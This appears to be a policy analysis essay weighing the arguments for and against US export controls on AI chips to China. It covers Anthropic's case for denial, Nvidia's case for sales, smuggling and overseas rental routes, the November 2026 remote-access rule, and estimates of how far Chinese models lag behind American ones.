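But in Anthropic's own second scenario, cheap Chinese models win over poorer countries although American ones are better, so a lead in quality can't be enough. Denial might help more by leaving Chinese companies too few chips to serve customers abroad. The Asia Society argues that if Chinese companies can use Nvidia's H200 chips at home, Huawei can export more of its own. Even so, chip controls can't stop a foreign company from running an open-weight Chinese model on its own chips. Ding mentions that Perplexity, an American start-up, offers its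 subscribers a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. He also doubts that technology spreads its maker's politics, since the internet did not turn China, Russia or Iran into democracies.

William Reinsch, who once ran the American export control system, supports Graylin and Rosenwasser's warning that controls drive other countries away. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he adds that strict controls encourage those countries to develop their own alternatives, and cites Washington's limits on Anthropic's models as an example.

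### How much to withhold

Anthropic wants stricter rules on chips, on renting them abroad, on older chipmaking machines and their maintenance, and on distillation. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Washington has withheld even the previous generation of chips because many weaker chips can together train a top model, and because with enough of them China could start building data centres around the world.

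The Asia Society wants to keep the list of banned goods about the same length but enforce it better. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. According to the Asia Society, the case shows that smugglers can defeat the present system of paper declarations just by relabelling shipments in a rented warehouse. The society wants exported chips to report their location. If Washington could confirm that chips sold to Abu Dhabi had stayed there, it could relax the rules for other countries.

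The Trump administration has tried to close the loopholes while allowing sales of older chips. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the administration had approved the sale of about 880,000 H200-class chips to companies with Chinese ties, though not all of those sales went through. In November the administration issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place".

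*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) would also allow sales, but would replace the goal of keeping China's chips a generation behind with that of keeping America's total compute ahead. This fits the Carnegie Endowment's view that the number of chips China can buy matters far more than the type.

Washington could also allow chip sales to China and block only the machines that make chips, which are the hardest items to smuggle. This would hold back China's own chip industry over the next decade and preserve American companies' revenue from chip sales. But it would end China's current chip shortage, so it makes little sense for anyone who expects the decisive years to be 2027 and 2028.

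People who favour chip sales often argue that sales keep China dependent on American technology. FDD replies that China's leaders, who wanted self-sufficiency long before the controls, will not allow lasting dependence. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in August 2025, Chinese official guidance and state media warned companies not to rely on it. China has since in effect blocked imports of the H200, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. These responses are good evidence that lifting the controls would not end China's effort to make its own chips. But because Beijing was already turning the H200 away, a ban on it deprives China of less than it seems to.

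### Checking Anthropic's claims

Anthropic would profit if its Chinese competitors fell behind. According to Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* (2025), Amodei answers the charge of self-interest by saying that Anthropic wants the same policy at every layer of the technology, including its own. In testimony to the Senate, Chhabra (2025) said that Anthropic bars companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they are based, from using its models. Anthropic loses some sales this way, but it also keeps its models away from competitors who might copy them. It is better to look at which claims can be supported without relying on Anthropic's word.

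Anthropic's figures on Chinese chip output don't depend on its own data. It says Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives the same percentages, using generous assumptions about Huawei's production. Since the numbers are identical, CFR may well be Anthropic's source, in which case there is only one estimate.

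Chinese executives also say they are short of chips. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business who called the shortage the company's most severe problem. Executives who want to buy American chips have a reason to say this. But after the November rule, Tencent's president told financial analysts that training would slow and updates would come late, which companies don't like to tell investors. The controls aren't the only constraint, though. Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told Congress that Chinese AI companies also have far less access to capital than their American competitors.

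The claim that loopholes and distillation explain why Chinese models are so close to American ones is harder to check, because much of the evidence on distillation comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. Beren (2026) disputes the claim in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* and thinks Chinese laboratories would keep progressing without American models to copy.

The November rule will help show how much time denial can buy. IFP estimates, according to the Hindustan Times, that rented chips abroad made up nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot, who said that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it loses all its overseas compute. Zhipu's next big model, due in November, is already late. These are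 early reports from unnamed sources, and a model due in the same month as the rule may be late for other reasons. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months, which would be a real effect but less than Anthropic's 12.

### How the case could fail

If Chinese companies lose most of their rented and smuggled chips and most of their access to American models, but are still only six or seven months behind at the end of 2027, Anthropic was wrong about what kept them close. Triolo told VOA that 2027 will be critical because it should show whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers.

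As ICLE noted, the case is also much weaker if very powerful AI comes late. The AI Futures Project expects China to make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s, or the late 2030s if America enforces its controls strictly, and it agrees that China will be in a strong position if AI only takes off then. Ding points out that in January 2025 Amodei was predicting transformative AI for 2026 or 2027, and that Anthropic now says 2028. It is hard to justify a policy that delays China by a year or two if nobody knows which years matter. Ding also argues that armies and economies take decades to absorb a technology like AI, so having a model first might matter little even if transformative AI arrives when predicted.

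America could also waste its lead. Being two years ahead of China would not stop Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from racing each other. Unless something else slows them down, they may never spend the six months on safety that Amodei wants.

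## The case for selling American chips to China

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wants to sell China more American chips and says this would help keep America ahead. In a December 2026 statement to House committees, quoted in Business Today's *US chip restrictions could strengthen Huawei*, he argued that restrictions give Huawei "a protected home market" where it can grow and develop rival standards before expanding abroad. He still thinks America should get the best chips first and have more of them than any other country, and that national security should rule out some sales.

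Much of the argument is about software. Developers usually program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, Nvidia's own platform, so switching to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting code. In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, Daniel Castro (2026) says Chinese AI companies relied overwhelmingly on American technology five years ago. When Chinese companies rely on American technology, Huawei has fewer customers to pay for its research and find the faults in its chips, while Nvidia earns money for its own research.

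If China depended on American chips, Washington could also threaten to cut it off. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, likened this plan to a drug dealer getting a customer hooked to gain power over him.

Some Trump administration officials agree with Huang. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in January 2026 that selling China a fairly advanced chip under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

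### What the lost sales cost Nvidia

Nvidia has a great deal of money at stake. In April 2025 Washington restricted the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules. According to NZ Herald's *Why Nvidia's dominance faces new challenges despite strong earnings*, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unwanted stock and purchase commitments, lost $2.5 billion of sales that quarter, and expected to lose about $8 billion in the next. Huang said that the $50 billion Chinese market was "effectively closed". According to Quartz's *Trump says Nvidia can't sell China its best AI chips*, China once accounted for roughly a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

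Republican Senator John Kennedy said he didn't consider Huang objective because Huang has "more money than the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost" and wants more, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). Castro has less at stake personally, but he is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which takes corporate donations.

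These interests don't make the argument wrong, but the claim that America needs Chinese sales to pay for research looks weak. Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter ending in July 2026, about double the figure a year earlier, although it was selling almost no AI chips to China. The next quarter's profit was $65.3 billion. Capturing the whole $50 billion Chinese market would raise Nvidia's annual revenue by only a little over a tenth from that quarter's rate. If Nvidia can already sell every chip its suppliers can make, a chip sold to China mostly replaces one sold to somebody else. Chinese sales would matter more if demand elsewhere collapsed.

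### Did the controls backfire?

Huang and Castro both say the controls are creating the rival they were meant to stop. This is true only if the controls have increased investment in Chinese chips or driven customers to Chinese suppliers. Even then, it is a reason to sell chips now only if sales can undo some of the damage.

The controls may have sped up China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips, which began years earlier, but the evidence from investment is mixed. Spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53 per cent in early 2025, according to The Cipher Brief, although total chip investment fell slightly. Moore Threads, a chip designer founded by a former Nvidia executive, raised $1.13 billion in Shanghai in December 2025, and its shares rose 500 per cent. Fear of being cut off probably explains some of this investment. But AI companies were attracting money everywhere, and nobody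 seems to have measured how much of the Chinese investment was due to the controls.

There is better evidence that the controls changed what Chinese companies buy. The government had pressed them for decades to use Chinese chips, but the results were disappointing because foreign chips were generally better, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. The state's main chip programme aimed for Chinese factories to supply 70 per cent of the country's chips by 2025, but they supplied about 30 per cent. Chinese makers of chipmaking machines also struggled to find customers, despite years of state support. After the controls gave companies that had ignored the government's appeals their own reason to find Chinese suppliers, these machine makers' share of the domestic market more than doubled.

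The Asia Society responds to the claim that export controls backfire by citing Beijing's long-standing wish for self-reliance. That wish explains the investment better than it explains the change in customers.

A better reply is that Beijing eventually went from asking companies to avoid foreign chips to ordering them to. In 2024 it reportedly told telecom operators to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027. In 2025 it barred government-funded data centres and Chinese technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025). The American and Chinese governments both contributed to the fall in Nvidia's share of the Chinese market, which Huang said in October 2025 had gone from 95 per cent to zero.

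Beijing might have shut Nvidia out eventually even if Washington had never restricted chip sales. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) compares chips with payment cards. In the early 2000s China refused to let Visa and MasterCard handle domestic payments, although they had better networks than China's UnionPay. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, but MasterCard did not process a domestic transaction there until 2024, by which time UnionPay was as good as its foreign rivals. Visa is still waiting for a licence. America wasn't withholding payment cards from China, so export controls cannot explain that policy.

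Still, China had let Nvidia dominate its market for years. The controls probably made Beijing act sooner, and they certainly made it easier to persuade companies to cooperate.

### The H200 experiment

Washington has twice tried to return American chips to the Chinese market. In July 2025 it agreed to license Nvidia's H20 again, and the following month it announced it would take 15 per cent of the proceeds. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia estimated it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth in the next quarter if political problems were solved. But Beijing warned companies against buying the chip, and sales were only $50 million, according to the market research firm TrendForce.

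In December 2025 President Trump offered something much better. The H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20, though Nvidia had already replaced it with its Blackwell chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the conditions that the Commerce Department set in January:

- Shipments to China could not exceed half the number of chips shipped to American customers.
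- Exports could not use up production capacity that American customers needed.
- Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers and follow other compliance procedures.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

The testing rule also gave Washington a way to charge for the sales. The chips are made in Taiwan, so they had to enter the United States for testing before going on to China, and Washington charged a 25 per cent tariff on them.

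ByteDance and Alibaba asked Nvidia about ordering the H200 as soon as Trump announced the change. But Beijing did not approve the purchases, and by mid-May 2026 Nvidia had sold no H200s to Chinese companies, although Washington had cleared about ten buyers. Trump said this was "because they chose not to" and that they wanted to develop their own chips.

In mid-July an American trade official told Congress that very few of Nvidia's H200 chips had shipped to China. Beijing then began to let some in. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Washington had licensed up to 100,000 to each company, but Beijing wanted most of those kept outside the mainland. It steered the companies towards Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough power to run the chips.

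Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November (CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China for the quarter ending in October, but that figure covers all its licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, and some of them may never have reached the mainland.

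On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* notes that the company gave no reason. Huang had resigned five days earlier over personal relationships, including one with a businesswoman whom American officials link to Chinese intelligence. He denies giving her sensitive information, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. Nvidia may have wanted to reassure Washington, or may have decided that chips stuck in Hong Kong weren't worth the trouble.

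### Who was supposed to become dependent

Chinese companies' behavior largely fits Huang's argument. By the end of October an unofficial seller could ask more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million weaker Nvidia graphics cards that American rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price. They also have a commercial reason to avoid Huawei, which competes with them in cloud computing and AI.

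The Chinese government was the obstacle. Triolo, whom Brookings quotes, explains that large H200 purchases could slow the adoption of Chinese chips and bring back dependence on a supplier that Washington "has repeatedly demonstrated it is willing to restrict". Beijing seems to agree with Huang about what unrestricted sales would do, and that is why it won't allow them. This is a weakness in the strategy of selling chips to gain leverage. The leverage comes from America's ability to cut China off, and a government that expects this has good reason not to become dependent.

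Beijing also found a way to use American chips without giving up on its own. According to press reports in July, officials told companies that they could buy a limited number of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000, but should favour Chinese processors for inference. Chinese chips are weakest at training, so Chinese developers would get American chips where they needed them most and Huawei would keep most of its other customers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned of something close to this in January, when he wrote that China would build its own chip industry "one way or another" and that sales would only help it in the meantime.

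But we can't infer from the H200 experiment what would have happened if America had never imposed the controls. Chinese officials had already watched Washington approve the H20, ban it and approve it again within about two years. Castro argues that nobody can build a billion-dollar business on a product that may disappear with the next change of rules, and the H200 carried that risk. Perhaps steady sales from 2022 onwards would have kept Chinese developers on CUDA for another decade.

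The experiment was also small and short. China was letting in more chips by the autumn, but Nvidia stopped shipping before it was clear how many Beijing would allow. The big order for weaker graphics cards suggests that Brookings declared the Chinese market lost too soon, at least if Beijing lets the cards in.

There is no sign that Washington's offer of an older chip reduced Chinese investment or took many customers from Huawei, which counts against the idea that such an offer can now reverse the damage. If FDD is right that China's leaders would never have accepted lasting dependence, sales could at most have postponed China's switch to its own chips. The backfire argument is therefore more persuasive as a criticism of imposing the controls in 2022 than as a reason to lift them today.

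A renewed ban could still hurt American interests. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told the state newspaper Global Times that a long halt in Hopper shipments could speed up the move to domestic chips. Chinese state media have an interest in making American controls look futile, but his prediction fits what Chinese companies did after the earlier restrictions.

### Selling Blackwell later

Trump has suggested repeating the H200 policy with a better chip. In November 2026 he told Fox News that he would allow sales of Blackwell chips "in two years or three years", because American companies would have newer chips by then. The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* notes that his term ends in January 2029, so the decision may fall to his successor.

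Waiting to sell a chip until it is out of date limits how much it helps China, but also makes it less attractive to buyers. A Blackwell that goes on sale in 2029 would compete with whatever Huawei is making by then, and with Chinese software that has had several more years of improvement. That is probably too late to keep Chinese companies on American hardware. Waiting makes more sense if the aim is only to earn some money from old chips without giving up America's lead, provided Beijing wants to buy them.

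Congress may take the choice away from the president. A Republican and a Democratic senator are sponsoring the AI Overwatch Act, which would stop Nvidia from selling Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. By November the act had reached the final negotiations over the annual defence bill.

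## Whether China can make, smuggle or rent enough chips

Even if Nvidia sold nothing to China, Chinese AI companies could still use Chinese chips, buy smuggled chips, or rent time on American chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total supply from every route at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s (Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2022, which analysts use as a unit), with a plausible range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that the leading chip designers have produced the equivalent of 20 million H100s in total, so China has the use of about a seventh as much.

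China clearly has enough chips to build good models, since Chinese companies build them. It is less clear that China can keep up, because American companies keep adding chips and Washington is trying to close the routes China relies on to get them.

### Making chips without the best machines

Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print each of the finest layers of a chip in several passes instead of one. This lowers output, because each wafer (the silicon disc that holds the chips) takes up more machine time. It also lowers yield, the share of chips that work, because every pass has to line up almost perfectly with the one before. If thirty extra steps each ruin one chip in a hundred, the factory loses about a quarter of the chips that would otherwise have worked.

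Stray defects ruin a larger share of AI chips than of phone chips because AI chips are much bigger. A wafer has room for roughly 60 large AI chips or 600 phone processors, so thirty defects could ruin up to half of the AI chips but at most a twentieth of the phone processors. SMIC's production of the processor for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro therefore did not show that it could make AI chips cheaply or in quantity. CSIS judges that the controls on chipmaking machines have kept China from getting past 7 nanometres in the near term. SMIC can partly make up for low output by buying more of the older machines, which is why Anthropic wants to restrict those too.

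The supply of high-bandwidth memory also limits how many AI chips Huawei can sell, however many processors SMIC makes. The United States has banned sales of this memory to China since December 2024. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit that covers AI risk, Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 per cent of its AI chips in 2026. The rest depended on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Stockpiles run out, so Chinese memory makers may have to expand just to maintain Huawei's current output.

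Anthropic expects Huawei's output to fall from 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 per cent in 2027, though Huawei may not make less, because Nvidia's output is growing so fast. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think-tank, cites a separate estimate from IFP, which puts Huawei's output in 2026 at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, about 1 to 2 per cent of the 6.89 million for the United States. IFP compares Huawei with all American production, not just Nvidia's. Nvidia accounts for around two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, so 4 per cent of its output would be a little under 3 per cent of the larger total. The two estimates are close enough that the general scale is probably right.

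Huawei's chips are also individually weaker than Nvidia's. The Hudson Institute says that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that Huawei's new Ascend 950PR is still weaker than Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

### A large share of a small supply

Chinese chipmakers are nonetheless taking a growing share of their home market. TrendForce projected that they would have half of China's AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS. The Decoder reports that Chinese companies supplied 1.65 million of the roughly 4 million AI cards shipped in China in 2025, or 41 per cent. Huawei supplied about 812,000 of these and Alibaba's chip unit 265,000.

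Chinese chipmakers' share of the domestic market can rise simply because foreign sellers leave. Suppose a country buys 80 foreign chips and 20 domestic ones in one year, then 30 of each the next. The domestic share rises from 20 to 50 per cent, but the country buys 40 fewer chips. Counts of cards sold in China also ignore differences in performance and leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute at the end of 2027, even after the growth in sales of Chinese chips.

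China's position would eventually change if it could build its own EUV machines. CSIS cites reports that scientists at a secure laboratory in Shenzhen have built a prototype, using former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. If these reports are correct, China has obtained people and parts despite the EUV ban, though the ban has kept SMIC from buying the machines it wanted. A prototype won't add much to China's chip supply for some time, because a chipmaker needs many machines that run reliably day and night, and China can't equip an industry from the second-hand market.

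In January 2026 the province of Zhejiang set a target of making chips at 7 to 3 nanometres within five years, but China fell far short of its national chip target for 2025.

### Smuggled chips

Some chips that count as Chinese are partly foreign. Huawei's 812,000 cards in 2025 were about four times the maximum that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, had given Congress for its AI chip output that year. The two figures may cover different products. Another possible reason for the gap, reported by Wccftech, a computer hardware site, is that most of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips contain processors from TSMC, which Huawei bought in bulk through third parties. If so, Huawei got round the controls by ordering under other companies' names, and customs officers looking for Nvidia chips would have had no reason to notice.

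A rule that Washington issued in November 2026 tries to stop chip factories from making restricted AI chips for Chinese designers. Factories must generally presume that an advanced chip from a Chinese designer is a restricted AI chip unless the designer has American approval or authorisation. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule removes two ways factories could previously rebut that presumption. TSMC has since suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and steered the designers towards much older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Those designers will have to compete with Huawei for SMIC's limited capacity.

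Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) starts from indictments and press investigations, which account for the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is higher, at 660,000, because much smuggling goes undetected, and its 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's total compute at the median, about a fifth at the bottom of the range and more than half at the top.

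IFP estimated that smuggled chips made up about a fifth of China's supply. That supply includes rented chips, which makes every other share smaller. ChinaTalk attributes most of China's compute to domestic companies and renting, and a smaller share to smuggling. Smuggling matters in each of these estimates, but they are too uncertain to show whether it is growing or shrinking from year to year.

Smugglers can defeat simple checks such as label inspections. One network that moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. But governments along the route can make smuggling much harder. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring permits to export AI chips. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 per cent, according to 80,000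 Hours.

That is a large drop for a paperwork requirement, but trade statistics record only what people declare. Some smugglers may have switched to other countries or to false declarations. Chinese customers may also have rented some of the chips that stayed in Malaysia.

The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how slowly the American government can act even when it has a suspect. Megaspeed provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in South-east Asia, and American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The following month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents checked the company's sites with Singapore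 police.

But the department did not put Megaspeed and six related entities on its trade blacklist until 24 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce was late. President Trump suggested that Commerce may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. If he was right, evidence alone was not enough to make Commerce act. Nvidia's refusal to sell probably did more than the blacklisting, since it came 17 months earlier.

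Investigators may also have missed a great deal. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which America bars from export to China (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). The claim remains unverified. Even if he is right, the companies could have rented the chips abroad rather than smuggled them.

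### Renting chips abroad

A company that rents chips never takes possession of them. It sends its data and software to a data centre and gets back a model trained on the chips there. For years American officials advised that export controls did not cover this service because the provider ships nothing to the customer, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts.

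In October 2023 the Commerce Department banned the export of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say whether this covered renting. So Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but it appeared that they could rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then climbed the list of the top importers of American AI chips.

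In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, which could have taken months to send over the internet. They had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips there and planned to train a model on them and take it back to China. 80,000 Hours, which reports this, also says that Tencent has a deal to rent top chips from the American company Oracle and that ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway.

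In October 2026 IFP estimated that chips rented abroad would supply about 24 per cent of China's compute by the end of the year and 31 per cent by the end of 2027. According to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, about three-quarters of the rented capacity was in South-east Asia. The 2027 forecast assumed that renting would keep growing, but a month later the US government moved to stop it.

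### The rule of 16 November 2026

The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced American chips to any data centre abroad that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a Chinese company. The limit also applies to companies from Macau and from the other countries under an American arms embargo, and to their foreign subsidiaries.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit equals roughly 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA, 2026, gives the same figure). If the engineers in Malaysia had rented ordinary eight-chip H100 servers, they would have had about 2,400 chips, more than three times the limit.

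Frontier developers train on tens of thousands of chips, so 750 is of little use to a Chinese company trying to catch up with them. The economist Garcia Herrero considers the limit low enough to cover almost any AI data centre (*ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, 2026). According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule treats linked data centres as one, so providers can't avoid the limit by dividing chips between them. The rule also covers a customer outside China who trains models for a Chinese company. Small, unlinked sites might still run finished models for Chinese users, since that work is much easier to divide than training.

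Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government thinks chips are especially likely to be diverted to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight adds that a similar requirement applies to exports to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

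Another exemption is for recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show each user. It could matter a great deal to ByteDance, which owns TikTok, but it doesn't cover systems that generate text, pictures or software. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also notes that, according to the rule's preamble, data centres serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days despite the exemption.

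The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

### Weak points in the rule

Under the rule, officials will consider each rental application case by case, whereas for most direct sales to China they start from a presumption of refusal. An administration that wanted better relations with Beijing could therefore approve many rental applications without changing the rule.

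It may also be open to challenge in court. WilmerHale notes that the Commerce Department had supported the bill on remote access that the House passed, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. The department has now acted without those powers. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* reports that Chinese companies can still lease data centres in the United States itself, and that the official text contains drafting errors.

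The biggest practical difficulty is finding out who the customers are. Before the rule, the Carnegie Endowment warned that controls on renting would depend on Washington's technical ability to enforce them. Washington has left much of this work to suppliers, who must ask a data centre about its customers and their owners. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier must presume that the data centre is serving a restricted company. This gives honest suppliers a strong reason to ask, but a front company with convincing papers could still get through, as Huawei's reported orders at TSMC did.

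Even so, the rule has already affected lenders. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion, for data centres serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, face delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. Nobody has reported a cancellation.

Chinese companies' budgets for 2027 are a better sign of whether Chinese chips can replace the rented ones. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips that year. It is now considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and services to Chinese suppliers, according to people who spoke to Reuters. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. Critics of the controls predict that they will boost Chinese chipmakers in this way.

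But if Huawei and its Chinese competitors could supply enough chips, the money would move to them. The same people expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and one expects Tencent's overall spending to fall below its 2026 level, because Chinese factories can't keep up with demand. Alibaba's chief executive has said the company may lower its long-term target for data-centre capacity. These plans are provisional, since the companies don't yet know how strictly Washington will enforce the rule.

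### Signs that denial is holding or failing

Renting should provide the earliest evidence of whether denial is working. If Washington refuses most licences and Chinese customers leave South-east Asian data centres after 17 February, China could lose the use of nearly a fifth of its compute, by IFP's figures. Denial will be failing if Washington grants licences easily, or if the same customers move to American data centres or rent through companies with no visible Chinese owner.

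Smuggling is harder to observe, but prices give some indication. H200 server prices on China's unofficial market tripled in the year to October 2026, which suggests that smugglers were not keeping up with demand. If prices stay high after Chinese companies lose their rented chips, the controls are probably limiting supply. A sharp fall could mean that more chips are getting in, or that Beijing has released the H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

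Chinese chip production is best judged by its total computing power. If Huawei's output is still around 2 per cent of Nvidia's at the end of 2027, the bans on chipmaking machines and memory are working, even if Huawei has most of the Chinese market. They are failing if Huawei far exceeds 2 per cent without processors from TSMC, if most of its chips use Chinese memory, or if a Chinese EUV machine starts making chips for sale.

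DeepSeek plans to train its next big model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027. Success would show that Huawei's chips can do most of the training for a big model, which matters a great deal to Chinese developers. But it wouldn't show that Huawei can make enough chips for all of them, because DeepSeek could train V5 with far fewer chips than the other developers need.

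## How far behind Chinese models are, and how much chips explain

In 2026 Stanford University's AI Index reported that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". It put Anthropic's best model 2.7 per cent ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. That spring the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models.

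These results can both be right, because a percentage gap and a time gap measure different things. Inc. Russia reports that in September DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a public ranking, while Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. That would put DeepSeek a month behind if American models had taken a month to gain those 2.3 points, or a year behind if they had taken a year.

Scores also bunch together as models approach the maximum on a test. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, put the gap at about 15 per cent early in 2026 and 9 per cent in May. Its summer figure was 6 per cent, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, and by the autumn it was about 3 per cent. Chinese models were certainly improving, but bunching may explain some of the fall.

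### Counting in months

The lag is hard to measure exactly because American models rarely have the same score as the best Chinese one. Comparing it with the American model scoring just below makes the lag look longer, while using the one just above makes it look shorter. scaling01 prefers to draw a trend line through each country's releases and measure the distance between the lines. This smooths out irregular release dates, but it can also hide a real change in the rate of progress.

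Epoch AI's seven-month average comes from its Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) on a single scale. A statistical model estimates together how hard each test is and how capable each AI model is. AI models get more credit for doing well on harder tests, and they can be compared even if they haven't all taken the same ones. By this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had lagged by four to 14 months.

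The estimated lag also depends on the rule for deciding when one model has matched another. Epoch AI estimates in *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. That figure is generous to open models, because Epoch AI counts one as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of samples, which allow for uncertainty in the scores. The lag would be six months if the open model's central estimate had to be higher. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

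Epoch AI measures the gap by release dates, but American companies often use a model internally well before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. Chinese companies tend to release their models quickly, so ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead to account for the difference. Release dates are right for comparing what customers can buy, but internal dates are better for judging who could first use a model for AI research or hacking.

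The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. Håvard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with published questions, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. He thinks Chinese laboratories may be training their models to do well on the published tests, possibly without meaning to, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*.

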